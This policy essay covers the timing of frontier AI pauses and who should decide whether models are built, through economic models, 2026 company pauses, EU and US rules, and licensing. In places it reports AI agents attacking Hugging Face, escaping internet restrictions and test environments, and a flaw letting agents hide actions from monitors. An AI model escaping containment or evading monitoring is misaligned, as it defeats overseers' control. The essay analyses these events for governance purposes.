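Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), assumes instead that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, so it is generally better, especially if people can reverse it. The two papers can each be right about different harms. Regulators can discover harms such as a chatbot's bad medical advice from use and then correct them, but use is a very bad way to find out whether a model helps amateurs make biological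 weapons.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers when society should stop using AI that is already running. In his simplest example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year until society switches it off, but each year it runs carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If doubling people's income always adds the same amount to their welfare, society should run the AI for 40 years, which carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should run it for only about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

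Jones's answer therefore depends heavily on how much people value becoming even richer. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, in the same work, Jones finds society should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. Jones holds the yearly risk constant, so his example doesn't show how long to wait for safeguards.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

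Bostrom, a philosopher, applies the trade-off between safety and delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, which a successful superintelligence would raise to 1,400 by ending ageing. Because 40 is about 3% of 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average person's life unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded about 97%.

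Launching immediately may still be worse than waiting for better safeguards. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with no discount for later benefits.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 1% | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
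| 50% | None | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | None | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A yearly fall of 50% in the risk is almost the same as a k of 0.7. Yet at a starting risk of 1%, Bostrom would launch at once, whereas the best choice in the earlier example was to wait 2.6 years. The results differ because waiting loses more in Bostrom's model. About one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so a year's delay loses about 2.4% of everything at stake, compared with only 0.1% in the earlier example. On his assumptions, and with the risk halving each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 3.4%.

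Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is finished, because researchers can then study the system itself. So he often recommends developing it quickly and then pausing before deployment, usually for months or a few years. This favors withholding release over not training. However, this approach depends on the developer keeping the system contained while studying it, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

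In a further version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The more dangerous the system is, the more likely it is to fail a test. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

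Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. That is a little unfair, since the paper recommends waiting in many cases, but its conclusions depend heavily on the choice to count only living people. Counting future generations would make extinction a much greater loss and so favour longer delays. In the comments under the paper's LessWrong version, someone who appears to be Bostrom would not defend counting only living people as the correct choice, all things considered.

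The paper's figures are also a poor guide to delaying an ordinary frontier model. A better programming assistant will not end ageing, so delaying it for a year does not lose 2.4% of everything at stake. A delay that would be too long for the superintelligence Bostrom considers could be sensible for such a model.

An older forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. If that is right, the people building a dangerous system should not decide alone how long to wait.

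### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses show how developers delay models in practice. The company stopped different kinds of work for different periods after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and after another agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September.

| What stopped | How long | What OpenAI wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Varied, from July | A judgement that each project was safe under new controls |
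| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Tougher research systems and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Until 1 October | Proof that it had closed the gap, and more attempts to break its own defences |

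The August pause was narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or customer products. Smaller training runs continued. According to Shepparton News, OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended and did not answer questions about when it had begun.

OpenAI said its new security standards involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring continues after the pause ends, so its expense comes from an ordinary safeguard rather than from waiting.

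A two-week delay is fairly easy to justify. If delay costs $100 billion a year, two weeks costs about $3.8 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of one by about one in 26,000. No test could measure such a small change, but fixing a known flaw in a model's containment could plausibly achieve it.

OpenAI ended the September pause by restarting training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length as 11 days, which counts from the incident on 20 September. Neither newspaper reports what the pause cost.

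OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some of these let the agents leave their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. It says it found no easy route out that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

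The work also helped other people. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and it could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released a corrected version. Benefits like this make up for some of what a company loses by pausing, though it could look for such flaws without stopping its training.

Anthropic was more reluctant than OpenAI to slow down. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures made slowing down unnecessary, as Axios reported. It later suspended some tests, and it postponed one model's pre-training to improve security. The need for better security explains why Anthropic waited, but it could serve as a condition for ending the delay only if the company also specified how much improvement was enough.

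### When a delay should end

A useful end condition specifies a test, a passing result and who will judge it. OpenAI's August conditions were weak by that standard, because "more evidence of alignment" could mean almost anything. OpenAI restarted its largest run once it had put new requirements in place, but that did not show that the safeguards worked. Twenty-three days later, another agent got past the internet restrictions.

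The response to that incident also shows why developers should rehearse their safeguards. In August, OpenAI expected staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first alarm. OpenAI may not have broken the 30-minute rule, which covers only the most serious alerts. But a drill would have shown how long a shutdown took.

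OpenAI's September condition, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported it, was better because engineers can check whether a particular gap is closed by trying to get through it. The promise of more attacks on its own defences was vaguer, because OpenAI did not say in advance how many attacks had to fail. OpenAI also judged the result itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

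A stronger condition might require that 300 simulated escape attempts, chosen and judged by an outside organisation, all fail. If the attempts were independent, that result would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. Showing that fewer than one in a million would succeed would take about three million attempts. Such a test can show that containment holds against known kinds of attack, but a developer needs other evidence to show that the chance of a catastrophe has fallen from 1% to 0.24%.

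A condition can also be so strict that no developer could meet it. In the earlier example, the risk takes about three years to fall to 0.2% and more than six to fall to 0.11%. It never falls below 0.1%, so a regulator that demanded 0.05% would be refusing the model permanently, even if it called the decision a delay. A pause with no stated condition can have the same effect, since a model loses its value as newer ones replace it.

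OpenAI planned to restart its other work after the September pause, but it openly announced that it did not plan to resume training the model that had got past the restrictions. An AI standard should require the same openness about every delay. The developer would state the test that the model must pass and a date for reviewing the result. If the model had not passed by then, the developer would have to give it up or explain why more time was likely to help.

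## Who decides whether a frontier model may be built, and by what test

In Europe and the United States, the developer normally decides whether to train or release a frontier model, and public authorities mostly receive its reasons for the decision. OpenAI, for example, set the conditions for ending its own pauses in 2026 and then judged whether it had met them, and few existing rules would have prevented this.

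### The European code and the Commission's power

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Code, a signatory promises to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

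If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 of the Code requires the developer to reduce them to an acceptable level before it proceeds. The developer must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it "as necessary", add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.

The Code therefore treats not proceeding both as a requirement when risk is unacceptable and as one of the available safeguards. Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and makes no exception for a developer that would find stopping too expensive. The Code also lists withholding the model beside ordinary safeguards as a way to make the risk acceptable again. Another measure gives limiting access to vetted users, and not publishing the weights at first, as examples of safety mitigations.

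The developer writes the test itself. For each main risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explains why a model in a given tier is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its evaluations have missed some of the model's abilities or users find a way around the safeguards. The Code's rules for this test leave out the model's benefits, so the test works like an upper limit of tolerability and not like justification. Whether a model may proceed depends on whether its risk is acceptable, even if the model is nearly useless or would save many lives.

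The full assessment can come later than the word "developing" suggests. A developer must complete one at least before it puts the model on the market, but during training it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses. It could therefore finish training a dangerous model before fully assessing it.

Before release, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. The report also describes how the developer reached its decision. The developer must disclose whether governments have any influence over such decisions, and the wording allows it to answer that they have none.

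The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the Commission's own power under the Act to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes such requests as a means of enforcing the developer's obligations. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the developer, and it can make any safeguards the developer offers legally binding.

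The power to restrict a model on the market or withdraw it could keep the model from European customers, but the provision does not mention training. Withdrawing a product also would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's models attacked it, because those models had not been released.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively internally. The law assumes the company will make such a decision but does not specify what would count as a reason to refuse. An analysis by the California Legislature calls the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower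 than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

New York's legislature at first went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. It had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

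One provision of the original Act required "appropriate safeguards", and the next prohibited deployment that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that had installed every appropriate safeguard could therefore still have been in breach if the remaining risk was unreasonable. "Deploy" also covered the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the prohibition could have applied to a company whose staff used an unreleased model to write its software. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

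The Act did not define "unreasonable". A court might have looked only at the size of the risk, or weighed the risk against the model's benefits, as courts can in negligence cases.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended Act removes the restriction on deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed changes as "a complete rewrite". The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, also cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

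The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) says no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, starting on 1 January 2027. This looks like a licensing requirement, but nobody examines the model before accepting the statement, which contains the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of a large developer's revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

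A more useful provision lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If the company has promised not to release a model that fails a certain test, releasing one is a violation. But the company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons, so it could weaken a test, release a model that fails the old one, and explain the change weeks later. It could not claim in the meantime that it was still following the old test, because the law prohibits misleading statements about its compliance, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

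### Federal advice and the companies' own rules

Voluntary federal advice is stricter than either state law. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises that if an AI system presents an unacceptable risk, including a catastrophic one, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This advice applies before release. But NIST leaves each organisation to define its own "risk tolerances" and, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, gives little guidance on how to do so.

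Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the company's firm commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy's comparison of benefits with risks is closer to justification than anything in the two state laws, but Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

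Google had adopted a similar test in 2018. If an AI application carried a material risk of harm, the company would go ahead only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The word "substantially" gives extra weight to safety, as gross disproportion does, but Google's test counts benefits to society and not just to the company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls the commitment very vague, since its effect depends entirely on how Google applies it.

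OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases before frontier training continues would put the burden of proof on the developer early, when stopping still saves most of the money. A safety case addresses only whether the training is safe enough, so it would not settle whether the model was worth building.

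The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds little to this. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company followed its rules, but somebody still has to decide what the rules should forbid.

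| Rule | Who decides | Stage | Test for proceeding | Status of not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Development, sale and use | Systemic risk is acceptable | Gate, and also a measure |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Sale | None in advance | Order to restrict or withdraw |
| SB 53 | Developer | Release and extensive internal use | Developer's own | Left to the developer |
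| RAISE Act, original | Developer, subject to the courts | Release and practical internal use | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Gate |
| RAISE Act, amended | Developer | Release and extensive internal use | Developer's own | Left to the developer |
| NIST framework | Each organisation | Development and deployment | Risk is not unacceptable | Gate, until the risk is manageable |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Training and deployment | Benefits justify the risks | Part of an overall judgement |
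| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Development, at the Critical level | Adequate safeguards specified | Gate |
| White House Accord | Each company | Not specified | None | Left to the company |

Most of the gates in the table depend on risk alone. Only Anthropic's policy explicitly weighs benefits. No company needs a public authority's approval before it trains a model.

### Setting the level of acceptable risk

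A gate based on risk needs a limit, which other industries often state as a number. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but under the text they could use a model's capabilities instead of risk estimates.

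*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends combining three kinds of threshold. Thresholds for the computing power used in training identify which models need attention, because computing power is easy to measure early. Capability thresholds then trigger particular safeguards. Risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, help set the capability thresholds.

A simplified case shows how the last step works. Suppose n people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a probability q₀ of succeeding with the tools that already exist, and q₁ with a new model that has no safeguards. If the safeguards remove a share s of the extra danger, the model stays within the limit when

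n(1 − s)(q₁ − q₀) ≤ θ

where θ is the largest increase in the expected number of attacks per year that society will accept.

Suppose n is 100, q₀ is 0.01%, and society will accept one extra attack in a century, which makes θ 0.01. The highest acceptable q₁ then depends on the safeguards.

| Share of the extra danger that safeguards remove | Highest acceptable chance of success with the unguarded model |
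|---|---|
| None | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.11% |
| 99% | 1.01% |

A developer with better safeguards may therefore offer a more capable model. No single organisation should supply all the numbers in the formula. The developer can best estimate q₁ and s, by testing its model and trying to break its safeguards, but intelligence agencies probably know more about n, the number of would-be attackers. If the real number were 500, a model at the limit in the second row would cause an extra attack every 20 years instead of every 100.

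Choosing the limit θ means deciding how much danger people should accept in exchange for a model's benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty. Neither the developer nor an intelligence agency has special expertise in these decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. Setting the limit in advance makes motivated reasoning harder, because a company with a finished model has a strong reason to find the remaining risk acceptable.

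The main objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably, and a strict limit would reward developers for producing low estimates. This is a good reason not to let the formula decide cases automatically, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends only that risk estimates inform decisions. But it does little to justify letting the developer choose θ, because that choice would be just as political if the estimates were perfect.

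### What to leave to developers

Developers should make decisions that depend on close knowledge of a model or have to be made quickly. During a training run, only the developer can see what the model is doing from hour to hour or stop the run immediately. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet in September 2026. A ministry that had to hear from the company, consult its advisers and issue an order would almost certainly have taken longer.

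Developers also know which safeguards are available and how much each would reduce a model's usefulness. If a regulator prescribed a particular filter, attackers might learn to avoid it before the rule took effect. The ALARP duty suits this kind of decision because it lets the duty-holder choose the safeguards and requires it to justify them.

A developer, however, knows its model better than it knows the people who will use or attack it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A regulator should therefore be able to require the involvement of outside experts on biology, crime or hospital security, who may see dangers that the developer's staff have missed.

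### What governments should decide

The case for public control rests partly on who bears the losses. Suppose a model would bring its developer £2 billion and everyone else £3 billion, but might cause a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. The developer's owners can lose at most what the company is worth, say £100 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
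|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £1.9 billion | £4 billion |
| 0.5% | £1.5 billion | £0 |
| 1% | £1 billion | −£5 billion |
| 2% | £0 | −£15 billion |

The developer gains from releasing the model if the risk is below 2%, but society gains only if the risk is below 0.5%. Between those levels, a developer that follows its financial interest will release a model that is bad for society. Making the developer pay for the damage would not solve the problem, because it could not pay £1 trillion.

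A developer's interests can also make it too cautious. If the same model brought its developer only £100 million and everyone else £4.9 billion, the developer would lose money at any risk above 0.1%, although society would still gain at risks up to 0.5%. A public decision-maker who counts everyone's benefits can therefore support a release as well as prevent one, for example by funding a medical model that no company would find profitable.

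The other argument is that people did not choose the executives who decide whether to build frontier models and cannot vote them out, whereas they can at least replace a government. This would matter even if developers paid for all the harm they caused. Whether a society wants machines that can do most of its work, or break into most of its computers, depends on more than the total gains and losses, because people may reasonably care about who holds power and what work is left for them.

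A minister who answers to Parliament would be better placed than a safety inspector to decide whether a frontier model may be built. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) declines to weigh national needs such as "keeping the lights on", and believes it lacks both the authority and the capability to judge them. Its inspectors can tell whether a reactor's cooling system is good enough, but that does not help them decide how much electricity the country needs. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty judging a claim that the country needed a certain model to compete with China. This would be true even if the British government kept its promise to widen what ONR may consider.

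Under a sensible allocation, elected politicians would decide whether developers may build a class of models and how much risk that class may create. A regulator with technical staff would check each model against those limits before training and again before release, and could order a stop if new evidence appeared. The developer would choose the design and safeguards, reduce the remaining risk under ALARP, and stop a training run at once if something went wrong.

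Suppose Parliament allowed models that could break into well-defended computer systems unaided, but only for use by organisations that protect such systems. A developer could then decide how to train one, and the regulator would check its containment, the security of its weights and the vetting of its users. The developer could make routine improvements that kept the model within the permitted class without a new decision from Parliament, but would need one for general release, however good its safeguards were.

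### Objections to public control

Companies may capture the authority that is supposed to control them. New York's prohibition on deployment lasted about three months after the governor signed it. Governments may also want powerful models for their own armies and intelligence services. Both state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

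A developer that makes the decision itself already has everything it could gain by capturing a regulator. The better response to the risk is to make capture harder. The body that promotes AI should not also approve it. Britain applied this principle when it moved decisions on nuclear justification from the energy department to the environment secretary. The authority should publish its reasons, and both the developer and people at risk should be able to challenge them in court. These precautions would work less well for secret military models, which may need a separate committee of legislators with security clearance.

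Delay is a more serious problem. If each decision took two years, as nuclear justification can in Britain, most models would be obsolete before the authority finished. It could avoid much of this delay by deciding on classes of models in advance, so that only a model with a new kind of dangerous capability had to wait for a political decision.

The regulator's checks could have a deadline, as the FDA's have had since 1938. The law would then have to specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would be reasonable for a model that the developer can switch off and that resembles one already on sale. The developer should have to wait for approval before publishing weights or training a model with a new and dangerous capability, because a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

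A third objection is that governments lack the necessary experts. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter accept that the AI Office has too few staff, and support expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. They add that a government can recruit experts by hiring quickly and paying well above normal government salaries, as Britain's AI Security Institute did to attract leading researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

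The cost would be small for the industry. If 100 experts cost £200,000 each a year, the unit would need £20 million a year. The chairs assumed that five to 15 developers would fall under the strictest rules. If ten developers shared the cost, each would pay £2 million a year. New York's amended law already makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them. A harder problem is that officials may hope to work for the companies later, and limiting such moves would make recruitment more difficult.

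National borders limit what any government can achieve. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Britain could refuse to let a company train a model in London, but the company might train it in Texas, and someone could still use it to help attack a British hospital. Britain would then lose the economic benefit of the work and still face much of the risk.

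This objection is strong against a small country acting alone but weaker against the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. A large market such as the EU also has some leverage, because a developer that wants European customers may accept conditions on how it trains its models. The EU does not fully use that leverage in Article 93, which refers to restricting or withdrawing a model but not to refusing one because of how the developer trained it.

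### Calls to slow down, and the opposition

In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions match the division between safety and justification, because scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe and the public would decide whether they wanted it.

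The statement does not specify how many scientists must agree or how to measure public support, so opponents could call the prohibition permanent while supporters call it temporary. It is also unclear how a developer would know in advance that a training run would produce superintelligence. A workable law would need a threshold that applied before training, probably based on computing power and the abilities of earlier models.

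Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed a less drastic approach, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies would coordinate the pace of progress and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

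Outside evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide a danger, but unless they can stop a training run, the company still decides whether to build the model. Coordination among companies would address the fear that a company which pauses will lose its lead. But competitors that agree to slow down may break competition law, and they might agree on a pace that protects their profits. A government could solve both problems by setting the pace itself or by approving the agreement in public.

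The US administration has shown little interest in deciding whether frontier models may be built. Trump said in late September that the country is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His executive order of 2 June explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, and Cooley reports that the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without passing federal rules, the disclosure duties in California and New York could disappear.

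The best argument for the administration's position is that an American slowdown might leave Chinese developers with the most capable models. If they really are only months behind, a long American pause would give up some influence over how the technology develops and might prevent little harm. But that does not show that the United States should have no power to refuse a model. A government with that power could still approve a model because a rival is close behind, and it can weigh the rival's progress more impartially than a company that profits from the release.

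Support for such a power grew towards the end of 2026, in the Senate negotiations and in Amodei's proposed legislation. Both proposals would move the decision earlier in a model's life or further from the developer. Their tests still concern safety, so a model that passed could proceed even if it brought the public very little benefit. The international authority that Hinton proposed in November would also consider benefits.

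### Licences and treaties

Licensing is the simplest way to let a public body decide whether a frontier model may be built. A company that trained a large model without a licence would break the law even if the model turned out to be harmless, so the regulator would not have to notice a danger and prove its case before acting, as it usually must without licensing. A British regulator could also attach conditions to a licence and withdraw the licence later.

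Licensing could protect established companies from competition, because a start-up may not be able to afford the paperwork. A threshold would exempt most small firms. Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, which few companies can afford. But training methods improve, so a model below that line may eventually be as dangerous as today's largest models. Government would have to revise the threshold regularly and base it partly on what models can do.

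An international agreement could stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules. Under the 2025 proposal for "an IAEA for AI", an international agency would certify each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The import restriction would be easier to enforce than a promise not to train dangerous models, because chips are physical goods made by a few manufacturers, while a training run can look like other work in a data centre.

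The scheme would have much less effect on countries that already hold large stocks of chips or can make their own. It would also need the support of the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips and would lose some of their customers. American officials might welcome limits on other countries' access but refuse to let an international agency judge American rules. Other countries could then reasonably see the agreement as a way to preserve an American lead.

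A narrower treaty might be easier to reach. The United States and China could agree not to train models above a certain capability until both had tested containment, much as rivals have agreed to limit particular weapons. Each would need to check the other's data centres, but neither would want inspectors to copy its weights or learn its methods. In September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. It would help one warn the other about an escaped model, but it does not restrict what either may train.
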